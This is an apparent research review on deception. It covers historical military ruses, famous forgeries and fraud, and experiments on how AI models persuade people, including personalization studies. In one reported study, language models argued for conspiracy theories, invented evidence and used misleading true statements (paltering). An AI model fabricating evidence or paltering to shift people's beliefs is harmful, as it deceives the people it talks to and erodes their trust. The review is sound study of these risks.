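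Whaley did not choose his cases at random either. He searched military histories for operations described as involving surprise or deception, and added a selection that involved neither. Choosing cases this way can distort the figures badly. Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus* found deception in 30–53% of a random sample of 40 historical battles, where earlier estimates had been above 80%. Those figures measure how common deception is, not how well it works. But historians are more likely to write about a brilliant trick than a feeble one, so a collection made from their books probably overstates success as well.

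Heuer thought that an earlier version of Whaley's collection, with 68 cases, confirmed his conclusions. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone attempted it, and 79% of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. These two figures can't confirm Magruder's principle on their own. Even if exploiting preconceptions made no difference to success, about 79% of successful deceptions would exploit them, because that is how often deceivers do it. The figures do show that experienced deceivers usually exploit preconceptions, and they may have learned to do so for good reason. The evidence that this works better than the alternative rests on the 21 cases in the second row of the table.

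### Forgeries that experts accepted

An army may need to fool the enemy for only a few days, but a forged painting or manuscript has to survive years of inspection by specialists, who often have firm ideas about what remains to be discovered.

In the 1930s art historians knew of only a few dozen paintings by Johannes Vermeer, mostly quiet domestic scenes. One biblical picture had surfaced at the start of the century, and some scholars suspected that the young Vermeer had painted more under the influence of Caravaggio. The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren forged a painting to match that theory, *Supper at Emmaus*, basing its composition on Caravaggio and using a seventeenth-century canvas. Dealers tested old pictures with alcohol, which softens fresh oil paint, so he mixed a synthetic resin into the paint and baked it to make it resist the test.

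A genuine Vermeer would normally have had some record of past owners. To explain why this one had none, Van Meegeren's intermediary said it belonged to a family who needed to sell discreetly because of the fascists in Italy. Abraham Bredius, a celebrated authority on Dutch art then in his eighties, declared it Vermeer's masterpiece in 1937, and a museum in Rotterdam bought it for more than half a million guilders. Agents of the art dealer Joseph Duveen had also seen the picture, and cabled New York that it was a "rotten fake". Unlike Bredius, who had a discovery to announce, they were deciding whether to risk their employer's money.

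Van Meegeren went on to sell several more biblical "Vermeers", some of them much cruder. By then experts could compare each new picture with the *Emmaus*, so the first forgery served as evidence for the later ones and changed what his victims expected of a Vermeer.

The Hitler diaries hoax also built on a real event. In April 1945 an aircraft carrying cargo from Hitler's headquarters crashed near Dresden, and Hitler's pilot later recalled how upset Hitler had been to lose important papers. Gerd Heidemann, a reporter for the West German magazine *Stern* and a keen collector of Nazi memorabilia, therefore had some reason to think documents might have survived. Konrad Kujau, a dealer who forged much of what he sold, supplied about sixty volumes of diaries, supposedly saved from the wreck. *Stern* paid about nine million marks for them and announced the discovery in April 1983.

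People who had known Hitler said that he disliked writing by hand. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, who had examined the diaries in a Swiss bank, knew this but wrote that the standard accounts of Hitler's writing habits might have to be revised. The number of volumes also impressed him, because a forger could have made do with far fewer. Handwriting experts had already matched the diaries to samples believed to be Hitler's, but Kujau had forged some of those samples too, so a match with them was no evidence that Hitler wrote the diaries.

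Trevor-Roper began to have doubts within days and expressed them at *Stern*'s press conference. Another historian, Eberhard Jäckel, had been sceptical from the start. He had published poems attributed to Hitler that turned out to be forged, so he had learned to ask where such papers came from. Less than two weeks after the announcement, the West German federal archives showed that the paper and bindings contained postwar materials. Kujau had also copied passages from a published collection of Hitler's speeches, including its mistakes.

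It is hard to say how much of *Stern*'s credulity was due to prior belief. The magazine had also spent a fortune, hoped for a historic scoop, and kept outside experts away to protect the secret. Any one of these might have been enough to get a poor forgery into print.

In 2012, Karen King, a historian of early Christianity at Harvard, presented a scrap of papyrus called the "Gospel of Jesus's Wife." In its broken lines of Coptic, the language of Christian Egypt, Jesus refers to "my wife" and seems to defend a woman's right to be a disciple. Most Christians would have found this astonishing, but King had spent much of her career studying early Christian disputes about women's authority, including writings in which Mary Magdalene is a leading disciple. To her, it was the kind of text that might well have existed. She claimed it showed only that some early Christians had discussed whether Jesus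 was married, not that he was.

King suspected a forgery when the owner first wrote to her, but she changed her mind after specialists in papyri looked at the fragment and thought it genuine. Laboratory tests later indicated that the papyrus was many centuries old and the ink consistent with ancient ink. But a forger can buy a blank piece of old papyrus and mix ink from soot.

The doubters concentrated on the wording. Francis Watson, a New Testament scholar at Durham University, argued within days that someone had assembled the text from phrases in the Gospel of Thomas, a well-known Coptic work. Others noticed that the text seemed to reproduce a typing error from an online edition of Thomas. In 2014 Christian Askeland studied a second fragment from the same owner, in what looked like the same handwriting, and found that its line breaks followed those of a 1924 printed edition. Two years later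 the journalist Ariel Sabar traced the owner, a Florida businessman who had studied Egyptology in Berlin, and King accepted that the evidence now pointed to forgery.

In all three cases, the deceived experts had thought hard about whether the content was plausible, and the forger had taken most care to meet their expectations there. Evidence of how the object was made, such as the resin in the paint or mistakes copied from a printed book, settled each case. Anyone who judges a fabrication by how believable it sounds, whether a historian or an evaluator of AI systems, is examining its most convincing part.

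### Fraud against individuals

Affinity fraud is fraud against the members of a group, such as a church or an immigrant community, by someone who belongs to it or pretends to. The lie mainly fits what victims believe about the swindler. They already think people like themselves are honest, and they see friends investing, so they may not examine the investment at all. Bernard Madoff, whose investment fund collapsed in 2008, found many of his victims through Jewish charities and social clubs. Harry Markopolos, an analyst in Boston whose employer wanted a product to compete with Madoff's, examined the fund's returns. He concluded that they were impossible and began warning the American financial regulator in 2000.

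Swindlers who practice affinity fraud rely mostly on choosing people who are disposed to trust them, and can tell them all the same story. Telephone swindlers more clearly tailor the story to the victim. In 2006 researchers funded by the investor-education foundation of NASD, then a regulator of American stockbrokers, published a study of sales calls that undercover investigators had recorded while posing as victims. The swindlers typically began with friendly questions about the person's family, finances and worries, and then chose a pitch to suit the answers. They might promise guaranteed income to a widow afraid of outliving her savings, or tell a man proud of his investments that an opportunity was only for serious investors.

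The recordings are good evidence of what professional swindlers do, but not of how much their questions helped. The people answering were investigators who were never going to be taken in, and no swindler read a standard script for comparison. Swindlers can also be wrong about which parts of their routine matter.

It makes sense for a telephone swindler to find out what his target would believe, because he loses the time he has put into the call if she hangs up. Herley's emailers seem to be an exception, since they do best with a story that puts most people off, but they have put almost no effort into each recipient when the message arrives.

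If so, scammers should find the absurd email less useful as conversation gets cheaper. By Herley's formula, a scammer who gains $2,000 from each victim and loses $20 on each person who backs out breaks even if about one in a hundred of the people he pursues pays. If a language model handled the correspondence and cut the loss to 20 cents, he would need only one in ten thousand. He would then have little reason to discourage sceptics with a silly story, and could try a plausible one adjusted to each person who replied. This is a prediction from Herley's model, not an observation of what scammers have done.

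### The cases nobody recorded

Historians can describe Fortitude South from both sides because the Allies captured German files and questioned German officers after the war. Forgery and fraud are much less well documented. A dealer who recognises a fake usually just declines to buy it, and someone who hangs up on a swindler has no reason to report the call. Nobody knows how many curators turned down a biblical Vermeer, and hundreds of forgeries may have matched experts' hopes exactly and still failed. Test phishing emails are an exception, because the company that sends them to its staff knows how many people ignored them.

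The most successful deceptions are missing from the known cases too, because people still believe them. Van Meegeren's forgeries are famous only because he confessed. In 1945 the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling a Vermeer to Hermann Göring, a far more serious charge than forgery. He told them he had painted it himself, and had to produce another "Vermeer" under guard before everyone would believe him. The known cases could understate how much fit helps if the fakes that fit best are also the hardest to detect, but they overstate it if many well-fitting fakes failed quietly.

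The record also covers few cases in which people mistook true stories for deceptions. Heuer suspects that such cases are common and that historians seldom study them. In November 1977 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, announced that he would go to Jerusalem to talk peace. Israeli military intelligence judged that this was most likely a cover for an attack, but Sadat arrived that month and addressed the Israeli parliament.

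## What personalization has added in AI persuasion experiments

Telephone swindlers questioned their victims first, but recordings of the calls could not show how much this helped. Researchers can measure how much such information helps a language model persuade people. They give the model information about some participants and withhold it for others, keep everything else the same, and compare how much the two groups change their minds.

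The experiments differ mainly in what the researchers told the model about its audience. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had models write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular personalities or values. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, and Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, gave GPT-4 demographic facts about each participant. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, went further and told models what each participant thought about the issue and why. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told a model about participants' work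 and hobbies, and Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, gave one a record of earlier conversations.

| Information about the participant | Experiment | Compared with | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Matz and colleagues, first two studies | Advertisements for people with the opposite trait | Participants preferred the matching advertisement for three traits out of four |
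| Demographics | Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4 messages written without the data | No clear difference |
| Demographics | Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 without the data | Odds of greater agreement 49% higher (−3% to +128%) |
| Opinion on the issue and reasons for it, sometimes with demographics | Hackenburg and colleagues | The same models without the data | 0.43 points more on a 100-point scale (0.22 to 0.64) |
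| Work or studies, and hobbies | Yazan and colleagues | The same arguments without references to the person | Less persuasive, when the tone was neutral |
| Earlier conversations, or a long questionnaire | Akbulut and colleagues | A model with neither | No measure of persuasion on an issue |

### Personality and demographic data

In their first study, Matz and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of iPhone advertisements written by GPT-3, an early language model. One advertisement in a pair was for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", for example, and the other for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants marked on an 11-point scale which advertisement they found more effective, and then took a personality test. A participant who was one standard deviation more extraverted than another leaned 0.40 standard deviations further towards the extravert's advertisement. Openness and conscientiousness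 had similar effects (0.36 and 0.29), but agreeableness had no detectable effect. In a repeat of the study with 471 people, the same three traits had smaller effects (0.29, 0.16 and 0.20). Telling some of these people beforehand that an AI had tailored the advertisements to different personalities made no clear difference.

It is hard to tell from these two studies how much tailoring adds, because neither included a generic advertisement. An introvert may prefer the quiet advertisement only because the loud one is off-putting, and a generic one might have done just as well. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports such an effect in charity appeals, where messages personalized to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Judging one advertisement more effective than another is also very different from changing one's mind. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments in which a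 chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it, but had no consistent effect on how much they gave to charity. Matz and colleagues used other measures in their later studies, and concluded from all seven studies, with 1,788 people in total, that personalized messages had significantly more influence than non-personalized ones.

Hackenburg and Margetts compared personalized messages with generic ones, which the iPhone studies had not done. For some participants, their software put the person's data into GPT-4's instructions and generated a political message for that person on the spot. Others read GPT-4 messages that weren't aimed at anyone in particular. Both kinds of message were persuasive, and overall they found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between the two.

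Salvi and colleagues had 900 participants each debate another participant or GPT-4 live for about ten minutes, on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the human opponents and half of the GPT-4 opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers measured how far their ratings moved towards the opponent's side.

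GPT-4 with personal data did best, raising the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent without the data (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). GPT-4 without the data raised them by 22%, but with an interval from −16% to 77%. Seeing the data did not make human opponents detectably more persuasive. Testing whether it made GPT-4 more persuasive requires comparing the two versions of GPT-4 with each other, so it is not enough that only the version with the data clearly beat humans. Each version took part in only 150 debates.

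The original article did report such a comparison, with a P value of 0.04, just under the conventional 0.05 threshold. In September 2026 the researchers published an *Author Correction* (2026) that fixed a calculation error and changed the P value to 0.07. Personal data raised the odds by an estimated 49%, but the confidence interval runs from a slight decrease to more than a doubling, and the researchers now write that they cannot conclusively establish any added advantage from this comparison. Many earlier summaries of the experiment rely on the uncorrected result.

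Pooling studies does little to show what personalization adds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (0.02 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.09). Only one of the seven, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, gave the model personal information. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that participants liked personality-tailored advertisements by a model about as much as tailored ones by people (51.1% against 48.9%). This result doesn't show what personalization adds either, because a model could match human writers at tailoring even if tailoring had no effect.

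### Opinions, reasons and dense information

Someone's age and party are a poor guide to what they think of a particular policy, and a worse guide to why. Hackenburg and colleagues asked every participant to rate their opinion on one of 707 British political issues from 0 to 100 and explain it in writing. A model then argued for a stance the researchers had chosen, in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the participant rated their opinion again. The three studies tested 19 models and had 76,977 participants, though some people took part more than once.

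The researchers personalized the models in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's rating and written explanation to the model's instructions. The second was to train models on about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations, roughly half of which came with this information and nine more facts, such as the participant's age, party and confidence in the opinion. In the third, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model, trained to predict changes of opinion, chose which one to send. The model that chose the reply had the personal information in half the conversations.

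None of these methods made much difference. Models without personal information moved opinions by 8.5 points, and personalization added 0.43 points, or about 5%. In the largest comparison, with about 25,600 GPT-4o conversations, telling the model the participant's opinion and reasons added 0.62 points (interval 0.23 to 1.01). The estimated benefit was below one point for every method tested in the three studies. These results don't contradict those of Salvi and colleagues, whose wide interval includes a benefit this small.

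Other changes increased persuasion much more than personalization did. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions about how to persuade. The plainest told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect 2.29 points (27%) larger than the plainest instruction did. The persuasive effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

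Two of the eight instructions asked the model to tailor its argument to the listener, and both made it less persuasive than the plain instruction did. In "moral reframing", the model appealed to the listener's own moral values (0.78 points worse). In "deep canvassing", it asked at length about the listener's views before arguing (1.53 points worse). Models following these instructions also made fewer factual claims. In the first set of conversations, they averaged 1.6 claims each, compared with 2.4 under the plain instruction and 8.9 under the instruction to use facts.

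Across all eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, personalizing to a participant's opinion and reasons added about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims. But the researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, and a model told to use facts may also sound more confident or write longer replies. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between versions of the experiment, a large share that still leaves room for other causes.

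When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. A model instructed this way deceives people to some extent even though nobody has asked it to lie.

### Why knowing the person might add so little

Personalization can only help if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose a city council wants to increase support for a new tram line and can argue that it will bring either cleaner air or shorter journeys. Half the residents would move 10 points on hearing about the air and 6 on hearing about journeys, and the reverse is true for the other half. A leaflet with room for only one argument would move residents 8 points on average, whichever argument it used. If the council knew which argument suited each resident, it could move everyone 10 points. But if every resident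 would move 8 points on hearing either argument, matching arguments to residents would not increase support any further.

Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as support for the theory that people respond to political arguments in much the same way. The theory would also explain why Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

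The tram example suggests another explanation. A leaflet with both arguments gives every household the one it responds to best, so the city does not need to know which that is. As long as the second argument does no harm, the leaflet moves everyone at least 10 points. Similarly, a chatbot that makes a dozen claims may give most people the argument they respond to best, so personal information would add little even if people differ a good deal. If so, personalization should matter most when messages are short. Salvi and colleagues' larger estimate fits this explanation, because they told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, but the estimate is too uncertain to provide much evidence.

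Yazan and colleagues came closest to separating personalization from the quality of the argument, because their assistant used the same prepared arguments with everybody. They asked 407 people to decide whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. For some participants, it explained each point with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. When the assistant's tone was neutral, these analogies made it less persuasive. When it was warm, with praise and emojis, the analogies made it more persuasive, but no more so than the neutral assistant without them. With every version, most of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it afterwards.

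This is good evidence that references to someone's background don't strengthen an argument. It is weaker evidence about fitting an argument to someone's beliefs, because the researchers invented the city so that participants would have no prior opinion of the project for the arguments to fit. The assistant also announced that it was explaining things "based on your background", which someone trying to deceive people probably wouldn't do.

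Yazan and colleagues also describe four experiments by Lin and colleagues that show how easy it is to overestimate the effect of personalization. In three, chatbots used the political preferences participants had given, and a later analysis found personalization to be the most effective strategy. In the fourth, the researchers added a group whose chatbot did not personalize its answers and found no significant difference between the groups.

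### What the trials may have missed

Critics of these results argue that the researchers gave the models the wrong information. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the iPhone studies, made this objection to Hackenburg and Margetts. In Yazan and colleagues' summary, personalizing a message to people's demographics should not make it more persuasive if those characteristics are not psychologically important to them. For example, a 45-year-old woman may not think about her age or sex when she considers nuclear power. Teeny and Matz recommended using personality and moral values instead. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their study was not conclusive. They had tested one model with one style of instruction, and had written that their findings might be a lower bound on what models could do.

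The objection has less force against the 2025 experiments, which gave the models each participant's opinion and reasons in the participant's own words. But an online worker's short explanation of a view on rail fares still contains much less about that person than a friend would know, or a company that has stored months of their conversations. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues came closer to that kind of knowledge by having 992 people talk to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model had summaries of the earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a questionnaire that took most people about 26 minutes, and a third had neither.

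Repeated conversation was the main reason people changed their views of the model's competence and usefulness and how close they felt to it, whether or not the model was personalized. Personalization did affect what people disclosed and how they responded to advice. The researchers did not have the model argue for anything, so the experiment did not test whether talking with someone for five days would help it persuade or deceive them.

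A second objection is that even the "generic" chatbots could adapt to each participant. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the model exchanged about seven turns with each person. If someone said that trams were fine but the council would never finish the line on time, a model without any personal data could address that worry in its next reply. The experiments therefore measured the added effect of having personal information in advance, not the total effect of adapting to the person.

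The researchers' figures suggest that adapting to what participants say could matter more than the personalization they tested. Conversations with GPT-4o were 2.9 points more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. If even a third of that advantage came from adapting, this would be twice the personalization effect the researchers reported. But a conversation also takes longer and leaves room for more claims, and nobody has shown how much each factor contributes to the advantage. Argyle and colleagues did not find interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

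This objection also can't explain the result of Hackenburg and Margetts, because their participants read a single message, which gave the generic version no chance to adapt. Their experiment is still open to the complaint about demographic data, and the later one to the complaint about conversation. No result in the table comes from an experiment that answers both complaints. Such an experiment would have a model write each person a single message based on their opinions and reasons, and have other people read an equally good message written without that knowledge.

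Models may also use personal information badly. Salvi and colleagues found hardly any difference in style between GPT-4's arguments with and without personal data. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues had 266 people discuss controversial topics with either a standard chatbot or one that had information about them. The participants hardly changed their opinions, but the chatbots moved considerably towards the participants' views. Personalization made both shifts larger. Developers train chatbots to satisfy users, so a model that learns what someone thinks may start agreeing with them. A model trained to persuade would presumably do this less.

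One reason to personalize a message is to get people to read it, which matters less when researchers pay participants to read or chat. Personalization might therefore add more in an inbox than in a survey. Most of these models are also old. The newest in the 2025 experiments date from that spring, and a current model could probably infer more from the same paragraph.

On balance, the evidence favours the view that AI persuades mainly through the information in its messages rather than through personalization, at least for political opinions and for models of that generation. The estimate that personalization adds 0.43 points comes from far more people than any other, and it stayed small when the model and the method changed. The objections are good reasons to doubt that this is the most personalization can add, but no experiment with a proper generic comparison has yet shown clearly that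 a persuader given more information about each person does much better.

### Falsehoods that match a suspicion

The whole dispute concerns arguments for a policy or a product, and a fabrication works differently. Suppose a property developer wants to turn a resident against the local council, which she already suspects of taking bribes. The developer could forge an email about a bribe, or an equally convincing one about the council hiding a safety report. If the bribery email would damage her trust in the council more, the difference is what the developer gains by knowing her suspicion. None of these trials tested whether a falsehood chosen to match a particular suspicion is more persuasive than an equally well-made one that doesn't match it.

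The experiments were also unlikely to show this effect by accident. Participants rated policies, and an opinion about a policy is different from a suspicion that something has happened. Researchers also chose in advance which side the model would argue for, regardless of the participant's own view. If a participant leaned the other way, the model could learn from her reasons what it had to overcome. A deceiver free to choose any falsehood would more often look for one she was ready to believe.

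Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly instructed Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information with one group. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts (0.73 points less, a difference that could easily be chance). This is a weak test of whether invented evidence persuades, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two groups received nearly the same mixture of true and false claims. The researchers also did not ask the model to match its fabrications to what participants already suspected.

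Bayes' rule gives some reason to expect personalization to have a bigger effect with fabrications than with policy arguments. The forged memo that raised Maria's belief by 40 points would raise Tom's by only about 9 if he gave it the same weight, because his prior is so much lower. Someone who wanted to turn Tom against the boss would do better to find out what Tom already suspects and forge evidence of that. But some readers will find such a memo suspiciously convenient, so the effect still has to be measured in an experiment.

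Dense information is also a poorer substitute for knowing the target when the information is forged. A chatbot arguing for trams can mention air quality, journeys, noise and jobs, and each listener can pick the argument that matters to them. A forged memo that showed the boss stealing, taking bribes and harassing staff would give Maria more details to check and might well strike her as absurd. A forger who can use only one accusation has to choose it well. Knowing the target could therefore help a lot with a few people, even though Hackenburg and colleagues found only a small average gain from personalization. An extra 8 points for one person in twenty would raise the average by only 0.4 points. Their result does not show that such a group exists. To find out, experimenters would have to start with people who already have a particular suspicion, much as they recruit people who are unsure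 about a conspiracy theory and have an AI argue for it.

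## AI arguing for conspiracy theories to people who are unsure

Like Maria, people who half believe a conspiracy theory suspect something but lack proof. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 Americans, that tested how far a language model can shift such people's beliefs. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. A model restated the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75.

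They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In three of the experiments, they instructed both chatbots to argue like a confident expert and allowed them to invent evidence. Every conversation opened with the participant's account of the theory, so the chatbot could address that person's reasons from its first reply. Participants sent four or five messages on average, usually over five to ten minutes, and then rated the theory again.

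Popular choices included theories about the Kennedy assassination and the moon landings, and the idea that the 9/11 attacks were an "inside job". An automated fact-check rated 91% of the chosen theories false and 2% true, so a chatbot arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for something false.

### How far the chatbots moved people

In the first experiment, participants talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost no safeguards left after extra training. Their average rating, initially 55, rose by 13.6 points among those who heard the case for the theory (95% confidence interval 12.2 to 15.1) and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against (10.1 to 14.1). The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o was just as willing to argue for conspiracy theories and about as persuasive.

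For the fourth experiment, the researchers used four of the most advanced models of the time with their developers' normal safeguards. Three of them mostly did as they were told:

| Model | Belief after the case for | Belief after the case against | False claims in the case for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
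| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly would not argue for the theories. It argued against them in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to support them, and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief among these participants fell by 14.0 points, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. Safeguards can evidently prevent this kind of persuasion, although the researchers tried only one set of instructions and a determined user would try others.

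Models with a higher rate of false claims were not more persuasive. Of the three newer models that complied, Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims but had the largest estimated effect in favour of the theories. However, the models differ in many other ways, and the confidence intervals for Claude and Grok overlap.

The researchers found that, on average, the AI was not consistently more persuasive when it argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, even though the evidence against is better. But the case against a theory produced more very large changes. In the first experiment it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for the case in favour. Maria's jump from 40% to 80% would therefore have been unusual. The typical person who heard the case in favour came away thinking the theory might have some truth to it.

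### Misleading with true statements

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it always to use accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before, but its arguments for them lost more than half their effect.

This happened in two ways. In 15% of conversations, the chatbot did not really argue for the theory, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the chatbot did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of what it had been in the second experiment, or nearly 8 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall drop largely to the chatbot's failure to comply. On these figures, at least half of the drop came from the chatbot making a weaker case when it did comply.

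Those 8 points came from mostly accurate claims. The researchers call this paltering, using true statements to give a false impression. The chatbot could stress suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two true claims side by side so they seemed to imply a third. Paltering was common even when the chatbot was free to lie. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second.

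Suppose Maria's firm issues 5,000 invoices a year, and a few dozen look odd for innocent reasons such as typing mistakes. If an auditor picks ten at random and six look odd, Maria has good evidence that something is wrong. If someone who wants to ruin her boss searches all 5,000 and shows her six odd ones, she has almost no evidence of theft, because he could have found six whether or not the boss was stealing. The invoices he picked are genuine, but they are little better as evidence than the forged memo.

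A fact-checker who examines the six claims one at a time would find nothing wrong. Similarly, an evaluator who counts only false claims would miss much of what the chatbot did in the third experiment.

The comparison between the second and third experiments is also a better test of what invented evidence adds than Hackenburg and colleagues' test, in which the instruction to fabricate barely changed the share of inaccurate claims. Between these two experiments, the share of false claims fell from 23% to 6%, and a chatbot that still argued for the theory lost about a third of its effect. A more cautious tone may explain some of that loss, since the chatbot was told to be accurate as well as persuasive. The researchers recruited the two samples separately and did not register a plan for the third experiment in advance.

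### Why people liked the misleading chatbot

Participants in the first experiment rated the chatbot that argued for the theory higher for providing new information (6.2 out of 10) than the one that argued against it (5.1). They also thought its arguments were stronger and found it less adversarial, but considered the two about equally unbiased. Ratings in the second experiment followed the same pattern.

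The most likely reason is that participants had picked theories they already half believed. A chatbot arguing for the theory told them their suspicion had been reasonable, while one arguing against it told them they were partly wrong. The researchers suggest that the case for a conspiracy may also seem more informative because it is more surprising. Making up claims presumably helped too, because participants could not have heard them before.

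Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against it. The difference is small, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts for people who are unsure. A reader who thinks a claim is 55% likely and trusts a source at 0.50 should raise her trust to about 0.52 if the source asserts the claim and lower it to about 0.47 if the source denies it. Anna, who was 80% sure, had much more reason to trust a source that agreed with her. The model does not explain why trust also rose among people whose chatbot had contradicted them.

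Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the chatbot complied, and reported higher overall ratings for the chatbot that argued against the theory. This is hard to reconcile with the results above.

### Corrections and social media posts

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory received a correction before leaving. They first read that the chatbot had probably told them falsehoods. Then they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and rebutted the false claims in it. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment began at 49 on a theory that the government controls behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft. This participant's belief rose to 99 after the first conversation and fell to 10 after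 the correction.

The correction more than reversed the deception, but it did not lower belief as much as hearing only the case against the theory. People who heard only that case ended 12.1 points below their starting point, about six points lower than people whom the chatbot had misled and then corrected. In the second experiment the gap was nearly ten points.

The conditions for the correction were also ideal. It came within minutes, it followed an admission of deception, and the model that delivered it had access to exactly what the first chatbot had said. Someone fooled by a swindler in a private conversation is unlikely to have any of these advantages. The experiments do show that people hadn't become attached to their new beliefs within a few minutes.

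In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share one opposing it rose by 22.2. The case for the theory had a much weaker effect. Claude and Grok each raised the proportion who would share a supporting post by less than 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant, and Gemini had no detectable effect. Even when the researchers counted only conversations in which the chatbot complied, the case against the theory changed posts about three times as much as the case for it.

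The researchers suggest that people may be warier of making public claims that could turn out to be false, because doing so could damage their reputation. If so, the result may not extend to fabrications that people can act on privately. For example, Maria could damage her reputation by accusing her boss online, but she could search his desk without telling anyone.

### What the experiments show about prior beliefs

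The researchers had good reason to recruit only people who were unsure, because firm believers and firm sceptics differ in many ways besides their beliefs. An experimenter who tried to talk believers out of a theory and sceptics into it could not tell whether a difference in the results came from the argument or from the people. With unsure people, the researchers could try both arguments on the same kind of person. Their results are strong evidence that a model can greatly increase a suspicion someone already has, but the study can't show whether that person is easier to mislead than someone who never suspected anything, because it included nobody of the second kind.

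Bayes' rule gives an idea of what to expect from the people they left out. If the average participant were a single person, the rise from 55% to 68.6% would imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The same ratio gives these results for other starting points:

| Belief before | Belief after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 4 |
| 25% | 37% | 12 |
| 50% | 64% | 14 |
| 75% | 84% | 9 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 |

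A person's prior should make only a modest difference to their gain in belief if it lies between 25% and 75%, the range the researchers allowed. Outside that range, it should matter a great deal. A firm sceptic, like Tom with the memo, could move very little without having resisted the argument. To show that people are less critical of claims that fit their suspicions, an experimenter would have to find that sceptics gain even less than the rule predicts.

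The experiments also can't show how much tailoring helped the chatbots persuade, because every chatbot knew the participant's reasons for belief and doubt, and no participants read a general case for the same theory. The nearest comparison comes from arguments against conspiracy theories. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied people with theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Some talked to a chatbot that argued against their theory, and others read a fixed list of the known facts. The chatbot reduced belief by 5.6 points more than the list for the Trump theories and 6.5 points more for the Kirk theories.

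However, tailoring was not the only difference between the chatbot and the list, because the chatbot also argued and answered objections. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found that a single message worked about as well as a conversation, so the back-and-forth may not have mattered much. That comparison doesn't show whether tailoring mattered, because both the message and the conversation were tailored to the believer. Of the changes tested in the paper, only telling the model to persuade without facts or arguments substantially weakened the effect. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that information matters more than personalization, and a generic case for a conspiracy theory with plenty of information might have done nearly as well as the tailored ones.

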